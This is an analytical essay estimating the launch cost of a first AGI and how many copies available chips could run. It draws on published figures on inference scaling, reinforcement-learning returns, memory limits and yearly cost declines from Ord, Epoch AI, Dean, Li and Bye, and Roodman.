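Kidd's post, *Scaling inference*, came out in January 2025, a month before Ord's first paper. It starts from the cost of o3, which OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier. o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average online worker scores 75%, but at its maximum performance it cost about $3,000 per puzzle. Kidd concluded that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. If the first AGIs were as expensive as o3, their developer could not immediately run them in overwhelming numbers.

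If a person takes ten minutes to solve one of these puzzles, $3,000 per puzzle comes to $18,000 per hour of human work, or 150 times the engineer's rate. The actual cost may be higher. In April, Ord (2025) noted on social media that the revised ARC-AGI chart put the cost of o3's low setting at $200 per puzzle instead of $20. He presumed that the cost of the high setting had also risen tenfold, from $3,000 to $30,000.

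But the low setting already scored 76%, slightly more than the average online worker. On the original estimates, scoring 12 points higher cost 150 times as much. If a person takes ten minutes per puzzle, $20 per puzzle is equivalent to $120 per hour of human work, which is the engineer's rate. The revised $200 is ten times that rate. So o3 reached the human average at one to ten times an engineer's cost, and the much higher figures were for beating that average. An AGI's launch cost could depend just as heavily on how strictly people define "about as well as a skilled human".

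Kidd's figure may still be a better guide to the first AGI than to later ones. When buyers can choose how much computing a model uses, models may meet the standard for AGI at their highest setting well before they do at a cheap one. Someone will probably try the highest setting, because being first is worth a lot to a developer. OpenAI was selling a tier at ten times the usual price in early 2025, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that he expected more of this as inference scaling continued.

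Kidd expected such prices to fall. He wrote that inference costs were dropping about tenfold a year, and the cost of matching o3's score has since fallen steeply.

### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

If pre-training has stalled, the obvious replacement is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In October 2025 Ord argued that this switch would not do much to keep running costs down. In his view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. The first reasoning models did improve somewhat at a fixed output length, but he found that most of their gains came from longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. A developer who relies on this training would therefore have higher running costs too.

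He also estimated that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The score rises with the computing used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the computing used on each answer in the other. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but each seems to cover a factor of about 100.

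The points in each chart lie close to a straight line, so Ord could compare the slopes. With 100 times more inference, the score rises from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rises from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. The second slope is roughly half the first, so a 60-point gain would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning instead of two, or 10,000 times more instead of 100. Without rounding the ratio to a half, the figure is about 4,300 times.

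He found similar results in other OpenAI charts. On another version of AIME, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He also compared successive models, assuming that each had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5. That fits his estimate that 10,000 times more training improves scores as much as 100 times more inference, which implies that ten times more training should have the same effect as about three times more inference.

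Developers could accept such poor returns at first because reinforcement learning used so little computing. When it uses 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total, but when it uses as much as pre-training, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord cites a report that xAI had roughly reached the point of equal use with its model Grok 4. He thought developers would then have to get most further gains from longer reasoning.

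Ord's figures also give some support for a cheaper AGI. If GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens, better training cut the cost of that level of performance by about two thirds, assuming the same price per token. Costs at the frontier could still rise, because developers used the newer models for longer and harder tasks.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed with much of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough reasoning, extra inference often seems to use computing more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps, so they cost more to run. But Epoch AI doubted the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of its charts, Ord was reading slopes from only a few points, and such results often depend on details outsiders cannot see.

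The figure is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the slope for reinforcement learning is a fraction k of the slope for inference, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 100^(1/k) times more training. Ord's k of 0.5 gives 10,000, and a k of 0.7 gives about 700. If the slope for reinforcement learning were twice what Ord uses, k would be 1 and the factor would be 100, which would remove the whole disadvantage he describes.

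Improvements that large are possible. Epoch AI cites a study, apparently *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which one training method had more than twice the slope of another, GRPO. The result shows that the slope depends on the method as well as the amount of computing. It does not show that Ord's slope has doubled, because the experiments used far less computing than o1 or o3, and OpenAI's methods may already have been better than GRPO. Khatri and colleagues, whose study took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, also write that the field had no established way to predict the returns to reinforcement learning, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

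Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the cost of training o1 and o3. Methods have probably improved since, largely through better and more varied practice problems. Developers have also put much of their effort into new kinds of work instead of further improving at mathematics and coding, so the AIME results may understate what the extra training achieved.

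According to the same reply, a high launch cost also need not last. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to use for the job. At the faster rate, the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. This decline would shorten the expensive period without lowering the launch price.

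Ord commented on Epoch AI's piece, and in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* the same month he still thought that the recent gains from reinforcement learning were unsustainable. He also thought that the growth of inference would run into limits, because developers would struggle to serve such models and customers to afford them. He suspected that developers would return to pre-training for some of their gains, and that progress would come from a mixture of pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. If so, the first AGI probably belongs somewhere in the middle of the table above.

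In a later comment, Ord suggests that very long reasoning could be even less efficient than his rule implies. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, it must work from a summary of its earlier reasoning, and Ord guesses that extra reasoning then helps somewhat less. Several agents working in parallel might do about as well, but they too must rely on summaries of each other's work. In an essay listed on his LessWrong page, Ord has since asked whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time. If it gains less, its cost relative to a person's will rise as jobs get longer, as he suspected in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*.

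### Why the first AGI might be cheap

Developers can often save money by training more and reasoning less. Ord's first paper gives a formula for the total computing that a model uses over its lifetime. Leaving out reinforcement learning and other later training, it is

C ≈ ND + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens of training text, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4, Ord uses a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Inference then overtakes pre-training after 10 billion answers.

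Suppose a developer could reach AGI with either ten times the inference or five times the pre-training, which are equivalent under Ord's rule. If pre-training now costs 1 and serving users now costs x, more inference brings the total to 1 + 10x. More pre-training brings it to 5 + 2.2x, because the model becomes about 2.2 times larger and so costs more to serve. More pre-training is therefore cheaper when x is above about 0.5. Ord understands that serving leading commercial models usually takes more computing than training them, which would put x above 1. Anthropic's serving costs in early 2026 were only about 40% of what it spent on training, research and internal use. But only part of that spending went on training the models it was selling, so its x was probably above 0.5 too.

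This calculation shows which kind of AGI a company would prefer to sell. But an AGI that is expensive to run could come first, because a larger training run takes months, while a developer can make an existing model reason for longer right away.

The writer Gwern argued in a comment on *Scaling inference* that the public might never see the expensive first version. A developer can use an expensive model to solve hard problems, remove the dead ends from its reasoning, and train the next model on the cleaned-up solutions. The next model can then reach similar answers with less searching. Gwern thought that if an AI cost 1,000 times too much to deploy, its developer would have reason to keep it private and repeat this process until the cost fell. The first AGI would still be expensive to run, but the first one available to employers would be cheap.

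DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched through many possible moves to choose a good one, and training taught its neural network to predict the result of the search directly. Repeating this made both the network and the search stronger. Within 36 hours of training, the program's play with search was superhuman, surpassing the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network could play at about the level of a human professional without any search, which took much less compute per move.

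Most intellectual work lacks Go's clear rules and definite winner. By October 2025, Ord had not seen any company use this process successfully on language models, which he took as a reason for doubt. Later models might also need more parameters to learn what the search finds, which would make each token more expensive.

Finally, today's agents may lack something that longer reasoning cannot provide. In Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, agents did worst on tasks that needed judgement. If a new training method or design provides what is missing, the resulting AGI may need no more tokens than current agents do. Epoch AI also reports that models seem to be getting much better at reasoning within a single pass, without writing out the steps, though this may partly require larger models. An AGI could also hand the easier parts of most jobs to older, cheaper models, which will be able to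 handle them by the time it exists.

### A range for the launch cost

The figures here are a judgement, because nobody has measured the gap between today's agents and an AGI. A reasonable starting point is the cost of agents on work near the limit of their ability. Epoch AI's 19-day run cost about a fifth as much as paying an engineer, if the task would take the engineer three weeks. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost about the same as an engineer.

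If better training closes the gap without making the model larger, the first AGI might also cost between a fifth as much as a person and the same amount. If the gap is tenfold, closing it with an even mix of larger models and more inference would make the AGI cost about 2 to 9 times as much as a person, while using inference alone would make it cost about 5 to 27 times as much. If the gap is a hundredfold, using inference alone would cost well over 100 times as much as a person, but longer reasoning might stop improving results before then.

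The evidence is too limited to strongly favour any of these routes. A fair estimate is that the first AGI is about equally likely to cost less than a skilled human, 1 to 10 times as much, or more than 10 times as much. The middle estimate is about 3 times human cost, with an 80% range from 0.1 to 100 times. For work that costs $100 an hour when done by a person, that means about $300 an hour, with a range from $10 to $10,000. These figures include computing at list prices but not the time people spend checking the results.

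The first AGI is unlikely to cost more than 1,000 times as much as a human worker at launch, partly because confirming that it was an AGI would be so expensive. Someone would have to test it on a wide range of long jobs. A thousand jobs of 40 hours each, at $100,000 an hour, would cost $4 billion.

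## How many copies the available chips could run

A developer that can afford an AGI still needs enough chips to run it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI would be enough to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the training hardware to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

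### Turning a training budget into worker-years

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust every parameter takes about 4N more. A finished model that is writing text only has to make the prediction, so the number of tokens it could write with its own training budget is

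6ND / 2N = 3D

The number of copies depends only on the amount of training text. The model's size cancels out because a larger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run.

If D is 15 trillion tokens, the budget is enough for 45 trillion. A worker who thinks at 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year uses 72 million tokens a year, so the budget covers 625,000 worker-years. If an AGI needs 100 times as many tokens as a person for each task, as it might if it depends on the long reasoning that Ord describes, the budget covers only 6,250 worker-years.

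Karnofsky's figure requires a much larger training run. For the computing used in training to be enough to run 300 million of these worker-years, a developer would have to train on 7,200 trillion tokens, 480 times as many as in the example. He was in effect assuming that an AGI would take far more computing to train, relative to the computing needed to run it, than the model in the example does.

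Amodei's figure is easier to reach because he counts copies running at the same time, and the chips remain available after training. If the 15-trillion-token run took 100 days, the same chips could generate 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. Over a full year, they would generate as many tokens as 2.3 million people think in their working hours. But two million copies at ten times human speed would need 200 million tokens a second, about 40 times what these chips can generate. Amodei was thinking of the larger clusters that developers were planning for about 2027. A larger model would offset part of the gain from those clusters, because each token would take more operations.

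### What the calculation leaves out

Chips do less useful arithmetic when serving users than when training a model, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory and some sit idle when few requests come in. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes that developers get about 40% of a chip's peak speed in training but about 10% when serving users. That difference alone would cut 625,000 worker-years to about 156,000.

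Agents also read a lot. If an agent reads three new tokens from files and test results for every token it writes, only a quarter of the compute goes to writing. Long inputs also take extra compute that the 2N rule leaves out, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones.

Other omissions make the count too low. Developers train models with reinforcement learning as well as on text, and generating the model's practice attempts takes computing that 6ND does not include. If this stage used as much computing as training on text, the total would double, and so would the number of worker-years it could provide. A developer also owns or rents more chips than it uses for training. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 40% of its computing for training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments, generating data and serving users.

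The calculation is also a poor guide to how the count will change as models grow. In the standard recipe, 100 times the training computing produces a model 10 times larger, so 100 times the chips can run only 10 times as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better methods would offset the extra computing that larger models need, keeping the cost per token roughly flat. Partly for this reason, he expected that developers could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

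### Counts based on real chips

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. They used the speed of those chips and a guess at GPT-5's size to calculate that the company could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic was about 20 trillion, and they settled on a median of 19 trillion.

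Converting OpenAI's capacity into a number of workers requires an estimate of how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make the capacity equal to 80 million workers. However, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on METR's tasks that take a person an hour, which would reduce the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

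For comparison, they also divided OpenAI's computing by an estimate of the human brain's, 10^15 operations a second, and got about 100,000 workers. This is the least useful of the methods, because the brain estimate is very uncertain and nobody knows whether an AGI would need more or less computing than a brain.

The measured token use is a better guide than the simple calculation's 36,000 tokens an hour. It is 3 to 28 times as high, which would reduce the estimate from 625,000 worker-years to between 22,500 and 225,000. But it was measured on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Denain and colleagues stress that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people, because current models cannot do much of what those people do.

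Dean's forecast covers only the AI researchers that a leading company might run on 6% of its chips. For early 2027, he expected 300,000 copies, each generating 230 tokens a second, about 20 times the speed of human thought. By the end of that year, he expected 600,000 copies, each generating 430 tokens a second, partly because the company would have shrunk the model to a fifth of its size.

The number of copies depends on how fast each one has to run. In one of Dean's examples, 1,000 chips of a hypothetical future design run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but the chips produce only about one-fifteenth as many tokens in total. A developer that wants an AGI to finish a research project quickly would have to run far fewer copies.

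*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives the broadest count. Li and Bye started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips the shipments for 2025 through 2027 would supply, and then how many agents those chips could run at once. The result is 33 to 171 million agents for frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Elliot Stewart in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of these chips unused for a while.

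| Estimate | Chips counted | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Training budget of the first human-level AI | A copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Amodei | One training cluster, about 2027 | A copy at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | A person's eight-hour working day | 7 million |
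| Dean | 6% of a leading company's chips, early 2027 | A copy at about 20 times human speed | 300,000 |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | Chips made worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | An agent running at a given moment | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, cheap models | Chips made worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | An agent running at a given moment | Up to nearly 2 billion |

These estimates are closer than they look. Dean's 300,000 copies would do as much thinking at any moment as 6 million people, which is close to the figure from Denain and colleagues. Li and Bye's figure is larger mainly because they count all the world's chips. None of the last four rows allows for an AGI that needs far more computing per task than today's models.

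### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

To write a token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, which stores results from earlier text in the conversation. A server can work on hundreds of conversations together and fetch the parameters once for all of them, but each conversation needs its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

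Dean's example shows how this limits the number of copies. His hypothetical chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and he reserves 1.8 for other purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes can hold caches for 440 conversations averaging 20,000 tokens each. For every new token, the chip reads the parameters and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each conversation gets 45 tokens a second. This calculation does not use the chip's arithmetic speed.

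But 20,000 tokens is short for an agent. Coding agents run for hundreds of turns and routinely hold more than 100,000 tokens in context, according to Artificial Analysis' *All articles* page. If each conversation in Dean's example held 262,000 tokens, the caches would be 13 times larger and the chip could hold only about 34 conversations. The 1,000 chips would then run 34,000 copies instead of 440,000, even if the model and the number of tokens it writes stayed the same. Developers can reduce the loss by storing the cache more compactly or by trimming old text. Different kinds of agents also need substantially different balances of arithmetic, memory speed and memory size, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), which is a reason to build different chips for different jobs.

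The total memory speed of the world's AI chips gives a rough check on Li and Bye's figures. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. With Dean's model, that would be enough for about 190 million agents writing 10 tokens a second in 20,000-token conversations, or about 15 million in 262,000-token conversations. Both figures are ceilings, because they assume every chip runs only these agents, at full speed. The total also includes chips that owners have not yet installed, since Epoch AI tracks shipments rather than deployment.

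Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, described by iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In the standard workload, a model already has 262,000 tokens in its cache and handles about 1,000 new ones per request. The index accounts for a chip's memory size and speed, the links between chips and the chip's ability to calculate with less precise numbers. By this measure, one GB300 can serve as many requests as eight H200s, Nvidia's earlier chip, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller.

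Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An estimate that started from the correct 2025 figure and assumed agent capacity grew only as fast as arithmetic would therefore have missed over 40% of the capacity that existed in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300. They made up about half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity but 73% of its capacity to run agents.

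The index estimates what the hardware could do and may be optimistic. When Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half the work the index predicted. Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth in total capacity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next system to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 8 for the previous step.

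### Whether a shortage of chips could stop an AGI from running

A developer could easily run a few copies. At the precision Dean assumes, 27 of Nvidia's B200 chips could hold a model with 10 trillion parameters, and at his price of $50,000 each they would cost about $1.4 million. A few more chips would hold the caches. It is less clear whether a developer could run enough copies to make a difference to its research.

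Li and Bye's lower figure of 33 million agents is a cautious starting point, but each agent would do less work than a full-time researcher. Going by OpenAI's staff survey, about 46 hours of agent work added the equivalent of a little over five hours of human work. At that rate, an agent running day and night all year does about half of a full-time researcher's work, so 33 million agents would do the work of about 17 million researchers. Denain and colleagues put OpenAI's total stock of chips at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. The world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A developer with the same share (about 7%) of the chips that Li and Bye count could run the equivalent of 1.2 million researchers.

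An AGI might need much more chip time than OpenAI's agents do for the same work. Those agents cost roughly $450 per hour of human work at list prices, and a pessimistic figure for an AGI at launch is $10,000 per hour. If the difference is all chip time, the AGI needs 22 times as much, and the developer could run the equivalent of about 55,000 researchers.

This number is probably too high, because OpenAI's agents may use more chip time per hour than the agents Li and Bye had in mind. Calculating from spending gives a lower number. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If running an AGI cost Anthropic 15% of the $10,000 list price, the same share as serving customers in early 2026, that budget would buy the equivalent of about 13,000 researchers. Denain and colleagues estimate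 that the frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers.

No developer would use all of its chips to run AI researchers, because it would also need chips to serve customers, train models and run the researchers' experiments. Dean expects experiments to take up 35% of the leading company's computing by late 2027, and running the AI researchers to take up 6%. With 6% of the chips, a developer could run about 800 AI researchers instead of 13,000, or about 3,300 instead of 55,000. Either number would still be a large addition to any company's research staff.

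Chip supply alone is therefore unlikely to make a first AGI too expensive for its developer to keep running, but it could easily keep the system out of the ordinary labour market. At the pessimistic launch cost, all the chips Li and Bye count would do the work of fewer than 800,000 people, while the United States alone has about 135 million full-time workers.

The developer could try to rent more chips. Much of the world's AI computing is outside the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the AGI earned more per chip-hour than other uses, the developer could outbid those users, at least where existing contracts and worries about model theft allowed it. But the developer would have no reason to bid if the AGI cost more to run than its work was worth. Competition for chips may also be fierce, since Mantell and Stewart report that demand for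 tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage that would most affect agents with long contexts, and an early AGI would probably be one of those.

A limit on copies should also loosen quickly, because the developer gets more chips and each copy needs less computing over time. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 copies of its AGI at launch and wants to run a million. If its computing power grew fourfold a year and its software didn't improve, that would take about five years. If the computing each copy needs also fell by two-thirds every year, the number of copies it could run would grow twelvefold a year, and reaching a million would take about 33 months.

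## How fast the cost of a fixed level of ability falls

Forecasting how long a first AGI would stay expensive to run requires a value for r, the factor by which the cost of a fixed level of ability falls each year. Published values range from less than 2 to 900. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured, and few of them measured anything like the work an AGI would do.

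### How researchers measure the fall

Researchers start by choosing a test and a score, such as 80% on a set of science questions. For each date they find the cheapest model that reaches the score and note its cost. The cost stays level until someone releases a cheaper model or cuts a price, so on a chart it looks like a staircase. To get a single rate, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost:

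ln C = a − bt

Here C is the cost, t is the time in years, and a and b are fitted constants. The yearly cost factor is r = e^b.

Some studies report a halving time or a quarterly fall instead. The halving time in months is

h = 12 × ln(2) / ln(r)

so a factor of 10 a year halves the cost every 3.6 months. Because of the logarithm, large differences in r make smaller differences to h. A factor of 100 halves the cost every 1.8 months, which is only twice as fast. If the cost falls by a share q each quarter, then r = 1/(1 − q)^4, and a fall of 50% a quarter is a factor of 16 a year.

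Epoch AI's price data for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, show how much the fitting method affects the estimated rate of decline. The cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a 27-fold fall per year. A line fitted to them and the four prices in between gives 40-fold, because it starts above the actual first price and ends below the actual last one. The fall was also uneven. In March 2024, the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku alone cut the lowest price from $6 to $0.50.

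These are prices per token, and the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If a new model's tokens cost half as much but it writes three times as many, the price per token has halved and each task costs 50% more. Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5.1. Despite the 75% cut in the price of re-reading, the model cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because its answers and reasoning cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). (Both figures seem to come from an older version of the index than the $7.63 quoted earlier.)

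### Epoch AI's 2025 estimates

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and conversation. The price per token for reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls had all happened in the most recent year and might not continue.

The 40-fold figure is for matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 answered only 33% of them correctly, and guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the trend describes how quickly a score slightly better than chance became cheap.

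The 900-fold figure appears to come from the trend in the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same test. That trend covers four models over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, a factor of about 60. The 900-fold figure is roughly what you get by extrapolating the fitted line to a full year.

Epoch AI also checked whether using token prices distorted its results. According to a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, it compared six of its price trends with trends in the cost of running the whole test and found similar declines. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the token price fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. This check is less reassuring for later years because nearly all the models in the analysis answered without long reasoning, and newer models differ much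 more in how many tokens they use.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarised the analysis more modestly, saying that the cost fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It added that if the trends hold, any ability that exists today will soon be very cheap.

### The cost of running a whole test

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, measures what a buyer would pay to run each model on an entire benchmark. The team recovered token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and multiplied them by Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used. Their largest sample, for the GPQA Diamond benchmark, has 138 prices for 93 models. The other benchmarks are a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

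Instead of following one score at a time, the study fits an equation to all the scores on a test:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)). It rises faster near the top of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for a model with a given score, and r = e^(−β₂). The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a cost-conscious buyer would ignore it.

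On that basis, cost fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions, 11.7-fold on mathematics and 4.7-fold on software. Gundlach and his colleagues summarise this as 5- to 10-fold. The 90% intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 for science and from 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics. For software, where the fit has only 13 data points, the interval is 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means that cost rose, so the software data do not establish that cost fell. With every model included, the rates drop to 3.8 for science, 7.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for software.

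The rate also varies with the score. Cost fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. The lower rate is consistent with the 40-fold fall that Epoch AI measured for GPT-4's low score, because most of that fall took place before or soon after the MIT data begin, leaving low scores already cheap.

### How much of the fall comes from better software

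A price can fall because software improves, chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink. To separate these causes, *The Price of Progress* uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it.

For open-weight models alone, the cost of a fixed level of ability fell 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on mathematics. The study assumes that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the two rates by that factor leaves yearly declines of about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which the study attributes to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs.

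It attributes the difference between closed and open models to competition. Comparing the rates for all models with those for open-weight models gives a rough split:

| Test | Algorithms | Chips | Competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 3.2 | 1.43 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Mathematics | 3.3 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

Each total is the product of the other three numbers, apart from rounding. The apparent effect of competition is very small on science but large on mathematics, which is a reason to treat this three-way split with caution. The intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap on both tests, so part of the effect may be noise. Closed models may also have improved faster for technical reasons.

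If the split is roughly right, a developer running its own AGI for research would not benefit from the competition effect. Its savings would come from better algorithms and chips, which together cut costs about 4.6-fold a year in these data. Margins cannot shrink forever, but software and chips may keep improving for longer.

### Newer models cost more while old abilities get cheaper

*The Price of Progress* also finds that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. This is compatible with the falling costs above, which are for a fixed level of ability. Suppose the best score on a test costs $1 per question this year. If frontier costs triple over the next year and the cost of matching a fixed score falls fivefold, next year's best score will cost $3 per question, and this year's will by then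 cost 20 cents.

The rise supports Ord's concern that developers are making progress by using more inference, but the starting cost is very low. If a science question takes an expert ten minutes at $120 an hour, the human cost is $20. A model that costs 30 cents per question would have to become about 67 times as expensive to match that. This would take almost four years at the low end of the range and about a year and a half at the high end.

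The study compares how fast scores rose with and without holding cost fixed, to see how much of the progress depended on higher spending. Holding cost fixed cuts the rate of improvement by about half on the science questions, but by only 19% on software and 15% on mathematics. The study suggests that reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to run. Ord argued nearly the opposite, that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful. The mathematics result is evidence against his view, although it comes from models that already offered good value and may not hold for the most expensive ones.

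### Coding tests with feedback

On some coding tests, the cost has fallen much faster than on SWE-bench Verified. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. For each one, a model writes a program, gets feedback on how well it works and revises it. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 65-fold a year, halving about every two months. Matching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, later matched that score for about a seventh of a cent per task.

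The two-month figure is misleadingly precise, because it depends on the method used to fit the line. An ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and the costs as noisy, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold fall in cost per year. Treating the costs as exact and the dates as noisy gives 1.7 months, or a fall of about 146-fold per year.

On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the same choice changes the halving time from 2.4 months to 1.0 month, or from a 31-fold fall in cost per year to a fall of more than 3,000-fold. The data cover only about a year and include a few large steps, so they cannot support a precise rate.

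### Roodman's estimate for 2023 to 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, has more recent data and counts the tokens that reasoning models use. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on average across five benchmarks with data since 2023. Roodman and Bye's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), cites coarser evidence that suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

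The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME, the three easier tiers of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, and two sets of puzzles based on chess and other games, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, from the Portuguese technology site Pplware. At each date, the analysis takes the cheapest model that reaches the score and multiplies its token prices by the number of tokens it used. It adjusts scores so that pure guessing gets 0%. On a test with four options, a score of 75% means answering 81.25% of the questions correctly (25% plus three quarters of the remaining 75%).

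Roodman and Bye give the example of OpenAI's o3, which could reach this 75% level on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall before rounding. That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average of 13-fold, which would have cut the cost only about 47-fold in 18 months. The fall may have been faster still, because Roodman and Bye date o3 to January 31, 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI did not release o3 itself until April.

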